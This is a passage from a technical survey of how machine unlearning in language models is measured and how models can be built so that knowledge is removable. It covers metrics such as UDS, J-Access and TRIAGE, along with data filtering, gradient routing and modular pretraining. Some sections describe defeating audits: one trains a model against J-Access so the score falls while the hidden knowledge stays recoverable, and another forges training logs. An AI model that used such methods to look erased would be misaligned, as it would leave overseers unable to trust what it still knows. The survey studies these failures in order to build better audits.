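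$$\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_{t,\ell}^{\text{ret}}\right).$$

The score ignores layers where this drop is 0.05 or less.

The researchers then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations, which gives $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$. If unlearning removed the fact from a layer, this drop should be as large as the baseline. If the fact is intact, the full model can still read it from the copied activations, and the drop should be close to zero. The score for one fact is a weighted average of the ratios:

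$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}\cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}},$$

where "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that the model looks like one that never saw it.

Suppose the baseline drops are 2.0 at one layer and 1.0 at a second, and the unlearned model causes drops of 0.5 and 0.8. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, so the score is $(2.0\times0.25 + 1.0\times0.8)/3.0 = 0.43$. The fact is mostly gone from the second layer, but the first has twice the weight.

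Lee and colleagues tested the score on 1-billion-parameter models trained without part of the forget set. A model that had not seen 10% of it scored 0.15, and one that had not seen half of it scored 0.50, so scores between the endpoints roughly track how much of the set a model missed. Scores above the top endpoint are clipped to it, which gives a model with thoroughly scrambled activations a perfect score. An auditor therefore also has to check that the model still works.

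Patching can detect knowledge that the logit lens misses. In one model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the phrase "historical fiction", the phrase scored as 80% erased on the logit lens but only 21% erased on the patching-based UDS. In several middle layers, the lens detected no remaining knowledge, although the full model could still use the same activations to predict the phrase. The lens decodes every layer with one fixed matrix, which fails if unlearning has changed the format of the activations.

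An average over many facts can also mislead. A different model, trained to reply "I don't know", scored 0.62 on yes/no questions but at most 0.05 on names, book titles and other details. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because "I don't know" at least contradicts a "yes" but has nothing to do with a book title.

### What the comparison of 20 metrics measured

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other metrics, using TOFU's fictitious authors and Llama models with 1 billion parameters. The table shows five of these 20 metrics. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange their activations.

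| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under rounding | Stability under retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| TOFU's truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Word overlap with the correct answer | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

Faithfulness is the AUROC for distinguishing 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. None of the 60 had gone through unlearning. The 0.971 therefore shows that UDS detects knowledge that nobody has tried to hide, which is probably easier than detecting knowledge that an unlearning method has suppressed.

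The robustness figure does come from unlearned models, 150 of them, produced with eight methods. UDS scored 0.932, which combines the two stability columns. One measures how little a metric changes when the researchers round the model's weights to 4 bits. The other compares the change $u$ in the unlearned model's score with the change $r$ in the retain-only model's score after one pass of training on the forget set:

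$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{|u - r|}{|u| + |r|}.$$

A metric scores well if both models change equally, as they should if the unlearned model has nothing to recover. But a metric can be stable without being accurate. According to Lee and colleagues, a single pass of retraining brings back a model's answers but hardly alters the deeper knowledge that UDS measures. UDS might instead be missing whatever allows the answers to return. The comparison also tests each metric only on models that the metric classifies as unlearned, so the metrics are not all tested on the same models.

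A UDS of 0.77 best separated the two groups of 30, and Lee and colleagues propose it as a cut-off for calling a model erased. Six of the eight unlearning methods scored below that, even in the configurations that did best on other tests. NPO scored 0.62 and RMU 0.67.

### Predicting recovery with J-Access

None of these figures shows whether a high score means that the knowledge will stay away. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested this in August with a score of their own, J-Access. It reads activations with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The Jacobian lens first estimates how the rest of the network would transform an activation, using the average derivative of later activations with respect to earlier ones, and only then converts the result into tokens:

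$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{T,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right], \qquad z_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Here $T$ is a later layer, and the average is over ordinary texts, token positions $p$, and all positions $p' \ge p$. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens.

To compute J-Access, the researchers ask questions that concern a forgotten author without naming them, and keep those where the model does not produce the name. They then check whether any part of the name is among the lens's top ten tokens in a band of middle and late layers. Let $A$ be the share of questions for which this happens. The score places the unlearned model between the retain-only model and the original:

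$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}.$$

If the shares are 40% for the unlearned model, 10% for the retain-only model and 50% for the original, J-Access is $30/40 = 0.75$.

Song and colleagues used J-Access to score 398 public unlearned models, all based on TOFU. Access was higher than in the retain-only model in 85% of them, and statistically significantly higher in 73%. The median score was 0.69. Models trained to answer "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, as if nothing had been erased internally, while NPO models had a median of 0. The scores agreed fairly well with UDS (the correlation was −0.72, negative because a higher J-Access means that more knowledge remains). However, the main version of J-Access detects an author's name, which a model might retain after losing the facts about that author.

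The researchers then retrained a sample of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about the rest. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer steps to recover (correlation −0.70). J-Access correlated less strongly with the share of answers that returned, at 0.35 overall and 0.45 among models unlearned with the same method.

Among models that passed the usual behavioural tests, the correlation with recovery was only 0.18. This is a serious limitation because ordinary tests already catch the other models, so an auditor most needs a prediction for the ones that pass. The correlation may be lower in this group partly because models that pass the same tests differ less from one another.

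J-Access could not predict which facts would return after retraining. Its AUROC for separating facts that came back from facts that did not was 0.504, where guessing gives 0.5. The best predictor, the answer's probability before retraining, reached only 0.582. Song and colleagues suspect that unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share, so the details of the retraining determine which ones return. A good J-Access score is therefore evidence about the model as a whole, but it cannot be used to assure a particular person that their record will stay forgotten.

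### Training a model to pass the audit

If low J-Access is associated with slow recovery, a developer might add the score to the unlearning objective. Song and colleagues tested such a penalty at three strengths, with three random seeds for each. For comparison, the table includes two groups of ordinary models unlearned with gradient difference, one with high UDS and one with low UDS.

| Model | J-Access | UDS | Share of answers recovered |
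|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, high UDS | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| Gradient difference, low UDS | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |

In the ordinary models, low J-Access and low recovery go together. The penalty lowered J-Access, but recovery rose. It apparently kept the names from showing up in the lens without removing the knowledge that retraining brings back. It also reduced general ability from 0.53 to 0.47.

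UDS did not falsely indicate deeper erasure, but it did not detect the rise in recovery either. It may also be possible to train a model against UDS, though Song and colleagues did not try this. UDS uses the original model to decode the unlearned model's activations, and a model could in principle learn activations that its own later layers can use but the original model's cannot.

Some proposals make a good audit result part of the training. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) calls unlearning auditable if a statistic that compares the original and unlearned models clearly separates forgotten examples from retained ones. None of eleven existing methods combined this separation with good forgetting, good retention and resistance to membership inference (working out whose data a model was trained on). The paper adds a training step that widens the gap between the two kinds of example, and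 a second component that hides the gap from ordinary users. A wide gap produced this way is evidence that the developer treated the two kinds of example differently, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the training aimed at the gap itself.

### Where did unlearning change the model?

TRIAGE, an evaluation method from September 2026, measures something else: which kinds of text an unlearning update affects. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compute how sensitive the loss on a set of texts $\mathcal C$ is to each weight $\theta_i$,

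$$F_i(\mathcal C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,$$

and then measure how much the whole list of sensitivities changes as a percentage of its original size. They do this for the forget set, for related text that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. A well-aimed method should cause a large change only on the forget set.

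The following results are for unlearning hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security in Llama 3.1 8B. RSV and Adaptive-RMU are two more of the 12 unlearning methods in the study. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions the model regained after a short round of retraining.

| Method | Change on hazardous text | On related text | On general text | Accuracy regained |
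|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.2% | Less than 1 |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 30 |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | At most 1.2 |

Models treated with RSV or gradient difference regained almost no accuracy. RSV had not lowered accuracy, so there was none to regain. Gradient difference had lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to the level of guessing, but it had also damaged performance on general text so badly that the model could no longer recover much. A low recovery rate therefore counts in favour of a method only if the method first lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions and left the model working.

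RMU was the only method that changed the sensitivities more on hazardous text than on related text, and the difference was only about one percentage point. DPO changed the sensitivities on related text by 17.8%, but accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether their measure detects hidden damage in such cases or a change without practical consequences. Across all 12 methods, the extra change in sensitivities on hazardous text, compared with related text, had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the extra loss of accuracy on hazardous questions.

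The classification also depends on the model and the data. RMU barely changed Qwen3 32B, and in Zephyr 7B it affected related text at least as much as hazardous text. Some estimates are very noisy. For gradient ascent, the change on general text was 15.3%, with a margin of error of 16.1. Since nobody knows where knowledge is stored in these models, no experiment could check whether TRIAGE had located it correctly.

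On TOFU, most methods caused almost no change in sensitivity. This result can't distinguish a failed removal from a successful one, because undoing a brief round of fine-tuning may require only a small change to the weights. Ataee and Triantafillou adopt the word "untraining" for this narrower task of removing the effect of particular examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or ability.

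### Are fictitious facts too easy to forget?

The published results for UDS and J-Access both come from TOFU, whose facts enter the model through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger already suspected that such facts are unusually easy to remove. Chew, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026), using two models that take both images and text. They compared real faces and landmarks with invented people and landmarks that the models had learned through fine-tuning. They then used NPO with the same settings to unlearn all four groups. The invented material disappeared quickly in the first pass through the data, while the real material faded much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

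Chew and colleagues also derive a minimum cost of forgetting something from pretraining. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which a score for the target knowledge has to fall, and let $K$ be the most that this score can change per unit of distance in weight space. The weights must then move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. The proof assumes that moving a distance $d$ lowers the score for other knowledge by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d$, where $\mu$ sets how quickly the damage grows and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much a small move could help. It follows that

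$$\text{cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough. For fine-tuned knowledge the cost can be zero, because the developer can go back to the weights from before fine-tuning.

The proof adds little to the experiment because it rests on an assumption close to its conclusion. The assumption is that every sufficiently large move away from the pretrained weights harms other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong one. The experiment used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning, so training all the weights might give a different gap.

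Chew and colleagues also criticise how researchers choose test questions. Many benchmarks for these models measure forgetting on the same images that the unlearning method trained on. A model may fail to recognise the photographs of Tokyo Tower used in unlearning and still recognise new ones. When Chew and colleagues tested on unseen images, they often found less complete forgetting and more damage to retained knowledge than on the training images.

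The form of the question can matter even more. After RMU, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions with an image of the subject it was meant to forget fell from 89% to 2%. On questions that named the subject, it fell only from 86% to 84%. RMU had cut the link from the image to the knowledge, so a test with images alone would have made the forgetting look almost perfect.

Text-only models show a similar gap between invented and real facts. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) audited unlearned models with several techniques for drawing out hidden answers. The techniques made little difference on TOFU but recovered much more on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. The paper suggests this is because the unlearning method trains on the exact questions and answers in the TOFU test, an explanation that doesn't involve pretraining. Real facts also have more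 connections to other facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, warn that a supposedly forgotten fact may still be inferable from correlated facts. For instance, a model that no longer states someone's nationality might still retain where they were born and which national team they played for.

A UDS above 0.77 is meaningful for a small Llama model's knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors. The same cut-off may not work for knowledge from pretraining, which may be spread more widely and be harder to separate from other knowledge.

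### Auditing without a retain-only model

UDS can partly do without a retain-only model, because only its baseline stage uses one. Lee and colleagues left that stage out and averaged the drops $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$ over all layers and facts. This ranked the 150 unlearned models almost the same as before, with a correlation of 0.994. A developer could use this ranking to choose the best of several versions, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough, because they wouldn't know what level a model without the data would reach. The relearning test also works without a retain-only model if guessing sets a clear lower limit, as it does with multiple-choice questions about independent facts.

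Outside auditors may have even less to work with. In SVELA, a shared task at the Italian language technology evaluation campaign EVALITA 2026, the organisers invented 800 people in four languages and wrote 20 questions about each. Participants received Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that had been altered by undisclosed unlearning methods. For each person, they had to decide whether a model had retained the information, forgotten it or never seen it. They had some labelled examples but no retain-only model.

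Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, trained a classifier on activations from the last four layers. Its F1 scores were 0.61 to 0.68 for retained people, 0.21 to 0.23 for people the model had never seen and 0.05 to 0.10 for forgotten people. The researchers suggest that unlearning made forgotten people look like unknown ones. A simpler explanation is that the classifier couldn't tell the three groups apart. In the labelled data, 65% of the examples were retained, 22% never seen and 13% forgotten. If the test data had the same mix, assigning labels at random in these proportions would give F1 scores of about 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13.

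The other entry, *Eraserhead at SVELA* (Berta and Cerquitelli), used statistics of the model's output scores, such as their spread and entropy. Its average F1 was 0.32 for the smaller model and 0.33 for the larger one, against 0.28 and 0.29 for the official baseline. Random labels would average about 0.33. On single facts instead of whole people, the entry scored 0.29 and 0.28. Neither entry gives good evidence that an auditor could do the task, though these results do not show that it is impossible.

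*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a more optimistic result. It presents an audit based on a "proof of ignorance", which needs neither a retrained model nor access to the original training process. Ye and colleagues applied it to ten unlearning methods and six datasets from areas such as news articles, house numbers and skin cancer. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning could pass. Methods that work by making the model worse on the target data failed and damaged the model in general. Methods based on the Hessian or the related Fisher matrix also failed, even when they came with a formal certificate of removal.

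Ye and colleagues report that the audit resists faked unlearning and extends to large language models. But most of the datasets named here are standard tests for classifiers, and a classifier's use of one training image is simpler than a language model's knowledge of a person.

*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a statistical test from Google Research that checks for significant evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions. Such a test can detect a failure of unlearning, but finding no difference may mean either that unlearning worked or that the test was too weak.

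### Can the weights prove that someone deleted the data?

Suppose an auditor had a perfect test of what a model knows. It would still not prove that the developer had removed a person's data and retrained. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why no examination of the final weights can do so. Training usually changes the weights in steps, each based on the average gradient over a small batch of $b$ examples:

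$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t, x_i).$$

A batch affects a training step only through its average gradient. Suppose the model has one weight, and a batch contains the disputed record, with a gradient of 3, and another example, with a gradient of 1. A batch of two different examples with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5 has the same average of 2, so it leads to the same new weight. If a developer can find such a substitute for every batch that contained the record, the same final weights could have come from training with or without it.

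The argument also defeats a natural remedy, which is to demand a log of the training run with every intermediate set of weights and every batch. An auditor would repeat each step and accept the log if the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights stayed below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The auditor has to allow some error because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest developer could keep the recorded weights, replace each batch that contains the record with a substitute $\tilde x_t$, and pass as long as

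$$d\big(w_{t+1},\, g(w_t, \tilde x_t)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the update rule. The developer would have an apparently valid log of training without the record and would not have changed the model at all. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, prove that substitutes exist under certain assumptions about the data, and find them in practice for standard models and datasets.

They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an audit must check that the developer really ran it. For this they suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces evidence that it ran a particular program correctly. The conclusion applies even to certified methods, because a certificate is meaningless if the developer ran something else. It also undermines any definition of unlearning that requires only that the weights be close to those of some retrained model, since the original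 weights may already meet that requirement.

The argument has less force against audits of knowledge. Suppose one document was the only source of a person's ten-digit phone number, and the model still completes the number after unlearning. Other documents could have led the model to those digits only by coincidence, and a random guess would be right once in ten billion times. The auditor therefore has very good evidence that the number is still in the model and came from that document. A forged log might still pass, because one document contributes little to any single step and the check allows a small error at every step. But if someone actually trained a model on the substitutes, those errors would add up, and the resulting model probably couldn't complete the number.

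If thousands of documents state a fact, we can't infer anything about any one of them from whether the model knows it. A model can also not know a record that its developer never deleted. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, some methods passed the audit even though the target data remained in the original dataset. That may satisfy a developer who wants a model without hazardous knowledge, but it would not satisfy someone with a legal right to have their data removed.

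Outside audits can also leak information about the people they are meant to protect. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider a model owner and an auditor who do not trust each other. They prove that for convex models, a simple class whose training loss has no separate valleys, an auditor who can only query the model cannot detect insufficient unlearning without also learning something about whose data was in the training set. Language models are not convex, so the proof does not cover them. But attacks that identify members of the forget set already work on unlearned language models, which suggests that auditing these models also conflicts with privacy.

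## Can models be built so that knowledge can be traced and removed?

Auditors of a finished model rarely have a retain-only model to compare it with. Before training, a developer can make later removal easier by leaving some data out or by deciding which part of the network may learn from it.

### Filtering the data before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) came closest to building a retain-only model at a realistic size. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. The weak filter did the same for most of training,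 but for the last 50 billion tokens a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

On a test of related but harmless biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete answers without a list of options. Their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either. A determined attacker could run more than 10,000 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues expect that good training text would be harder to get than compute.

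These models differ slightly from retain-only models. The researchers preferred to filter too much rather than too little, and they replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining text and, with the weak filter, adding other scientific documents. Comparing these models with the unfiltered model therefore measures slightly more than the effect of the deletion.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the prompt contained the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Combining filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

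O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. This speculation fits Rosser and Lee's experiments on OLMo 3, in which almost any fine-tuning data brought out most of the habits they tried to filter.

Dropping whole documents is also crude. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention that GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. They trained a classifier to label single tokens as medical, then either ignored those tokens when computing the loss or replaced them with a placeholder. With placeholders, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered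 model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. For both methods, this gap in compute widened with model size.

### Reserving part of the network

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who also wants a version with virology for a vaccine laboratory needs another pretraining run. *Gradient routing* trains one model on everything but controls which weights learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that reserves some attention heads and MLP units for the forget set and treats each training text according to its label:

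| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Retain | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| None | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The middle row prepares the rest of the network to work without them.

The main advantage over filtering is that some forget-set texts can go unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to *absorption*. Suppose that a model's prediction on virology text is $a + b$, where $b$ is a reserved weight and $a$ an ordinary one, and that the loss is $\tfrac12(1 - a - b)^2$. Both weights start at 0. Labelled texts change only $b$ and move it towards 1. If $b$ is already 1 when an unlabelled virology text arrives, the error is zero and $a$ does not change. If $b$ is 0.5, the two weights split the remaining error equally, so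 $a$ can rise to at most 0.25. With a filter there is no $b$, so unlabelled texts can push $a$ to 1.

Cloud and colleagues found something similar when they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also came to point along that dimension.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the ordinary weights. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that misses the same texts has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This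 tolerance of missing labels matters because real labels are poor. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with biology as the forget set, reserving the same small part of each layer that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. To test whether the knowledge was gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology and counted the steps until they matched a model that had never lost it:

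| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Filter out biology articles | 325 |
| Also filter out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Reserve weights and delete them | 350 |

General damage may account for some of the last figure, since this model was also slightly worse at other subjects. The researchers also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to make them equally weak. In that comparison, its later recovery was similar to that of the model trained without biology articles. It needed about 5 to 6% more compute to match an ordinary model on general text.

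Earlier results were less selective. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to reserved units in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on virology-related papers. The damage looked selective only after some repair training and a little retraining on virology, when the remaining increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on the virology papers.

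### Removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module for each subject to every layer, next to a large core MLP $E_1$ that is always on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\},\quad m_1 = 1.$$

With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run yields 16 possible configurations.

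The separation is partial. In the main experiment, training on text about these subjects always updated the subject's own module, but half of the time it also updated the core. This helps the model learn the subject but leaves the knowledge less isolated.

Roland and colleagues measure removal by finding how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same loss as the model being tested. A score of 1 means the tested model is as good as the finished ordinary model, so lower scores mean more was removed. On children's stories about a topic to be forgotten, GRAM scored 0.61 and a model trained on filtered data scored 0.65. Neither score is close to zero because predicting any story depends mostly on ordinary English. In a model with 800 million parameters and realistic text, GRAM again matched filtering when every document had a label. When the researchers removed half of the labels,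 GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects to be forgotten and filtering scored 0.85.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and larger models were harder to retrain on the deleted subject. However, the researchers retrained every model on the same 0.5 million tokens, which is a smaller share of the original training data for larger models, and an attacker with more text would do better. They also trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and do not know whether later instruction tuning would preserve the separation.

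For subjects with complete labels, a simpler design that pretrains a model on the core data, freezes it and trains a LoRA adapter for each subject did about as well. GRAM's advantages were that it tolerated missing labels and that several modules could be on at once without interfering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that no production Claude model uses GRAM and that the company is unsure whether any ever will. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

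*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to fine-tuning larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It routes updates into adapters on a frozen pretrained model, so it can isolate what the model learns in fine-tuning but not what it learned in pretraining.

### Keeping facts in a database

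A *limited memory language model* learns to look facts up instead of recalling them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models trained from scratch to write lookup calls as they generate text. The calls query a database of 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. The developers built this database by annotating the whole pretraining corpus. Removing a fact should then only require deleting its entry.

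Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested this on a model with 382 million parameters. They asked each question with the database intact, with the entry and its aliases deleted, and with the entry deleted and lookup switched off. A correct answer without lookup must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the answer is correct after deletion only when lookup is on, other entries supplied it.

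Over 12,228 tests, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time when lookup was off. When lookup was on, the rate was 0.7% with the original database and 13.6% with small databases that the researchers had filled with related entries. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model still answered correctly from another entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the "Government of United States".

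The 13.6% is worse than it seems because the model answered only about a third of these questions correctly with the entries intact, so roughly two fifths of its correct answers remained after deletion. But one setting probably inflates the figure, because it made the software return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. A stricter lookup would recover fewer deleted facts, but might also miss more of the facts that should stay.

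The 0.11% is weaker evidence of erasure than it looks. The model learned to rely on lookup, so it could be failing to answer without lookup because the knowledge is suppressed rather than erased. A relearning test would help distinguish the two.

### An ensemble with an exact counterfactual

Removing a subject or a fact doesn't reveal which training examples produced a particular output. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, built image generators that let them find this out without retraining. A diffusion model starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts a cleaner image. Their "diffusion ensemble" averages the predictions of several such models, each trained separately on a different part of the data. To remove an artist, they switch off every model trained on the artist's work and generate the image again from the same noise.

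The difficulty is to remove one artist without losing any other. Each artist gets a code of ones and zeros, and component $i$ trains on that artist's work only if digit $i$ is 1. With four components and two ones per code, there are six codes:

$$1100,\quad 1010,\quad 1001,\quad 0110,\quad 0101,\quad 0011.$$

Removing the artist with code 1100 switches off components 1 and 2. Each of the other five artists has a 1 in position 3 or 4, so at least one of their components stays on. In general, $n$ components can serve up to $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$ artists, so 12 components would cover the 744 artists in one of the paper's examples, whereas retraining would take 744 models.

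For a generated image $y$, let $y'_i$ be the image that results without unit $i$, which can be a single picture, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. The *counterfactual radius* is the largest change that any one removal causes:

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i\, d(y, y'_i).$$

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly as a power law ($R^2 = 0.85$ for differences between pixels and 0.59 for differences in meaning). They call this *attribution decay*. For instance, the training image closest to one generated landscape was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work from the 50,000 training pictures barely changed the generated image.

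Several checks support the finding. The decay also appeared with text prompts, when the researchers retrained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small sets of handwritten digits, and when they removed the same share of the data at every size. The ensembles' images were about as good as those of single models, though they were blurrier when the training sets were small.

The method is exact in one respect, because none of the remaining components was trained on the removed work. But it also changes how much the other artists contribute. In the example with four components, the artist with code 0011 now contributes to every remaining component, while the others contribute to only one. A change in the image may therefore have causes other than the missing artist, which makes it harder to interpret than an image that stays the same.

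How often outputs count as unattributable also depends on how small a change must be to count as no change. When the researchers restricted pixels to black or white so that images could match exactly, only 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed identical under every removal. The result for artists comes from just two ensembles.

MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) quotes Dai's argument that data whose removal changes nothing did not affect the output. That goes too far if the data is redundant. If two documents are each enough to teach a trait, removing either one alone changes nothing. The paper's own claim is narrower and covers only single images, people and artists, so larger groups may still be responsible for an output. Large image generators also produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million, and these may well have an identifiable source.

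Whether attribution decays in language models is an open question, as MIT notes. Dai and Gifford conjecture that it does, because they attribute the decay to redundancy in the data rather than the type of model. Some results on text are consistent with this. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues' model still got most facts right after they retrained it without the sentences that stated them. But some details in text, such as a phone number, appear in only one document, and removing that document should still matter for those details however large the corpus is.

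### Prototypes of training text

The company Guide Labs builds a link to the training data into the output layer. In its own account, Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, describe models that learn up to 16,384 "prototypes", vectors that each stand for a cluster of similar training contexts. For each token, the model writes its final activations as a sum of a few prototypes $p_i$ and a remainder $r$, so the output scores split exactly into

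$$\ell = W r + \sum_i \alpha_i\, W p_i,$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and $\alpha_i \ge 0$ measures how strongly each prototype is active. The software then shows the training snippets closest to the active prototypes, which takes no gradients and no search through the corpus.

The sum shows exactly how much each prototype contributed to the score. The link between a prototype and its snippets relies on similarity, and Ley and Adebayo do not test this link by removing the snippets and retraining. More than half of the prototypes concern word forms and grammar, so they help little in tracing where a claim came from.

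Guide Labs reports under 2% more training time and a loss within 5% of an ordinary model's. A 5% increase in loss is large here. The 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM model had a loss of 2.84, worse than the 2.78 for an ordinary model half its size, although it scored slightly higher than that model on standard tasks.

### What each design costs

| Design | Largest scale shown | Labels needed | Main cost |
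|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 6.9 billion parameters | Every document | A pretraining run for each version |
| Token filtering | 1.8 billion | Every token | The same |
| Reserved weights | 0.7 billion | Some documents or tokens | 5–6% more compute, measured at 254 million parameters |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Some documents, by subject | Up to 10% more active MLP weights, and a more complicated training process |
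| Fact database | 382 million | Every fact in the corpus | Building and maintaining the database |
| Diffusion ensemble | 162,770 images | The creator or subject, unless each image is its own unit | Training and running several models |
| PRISM | 1.6 billion | None | Higher loss |

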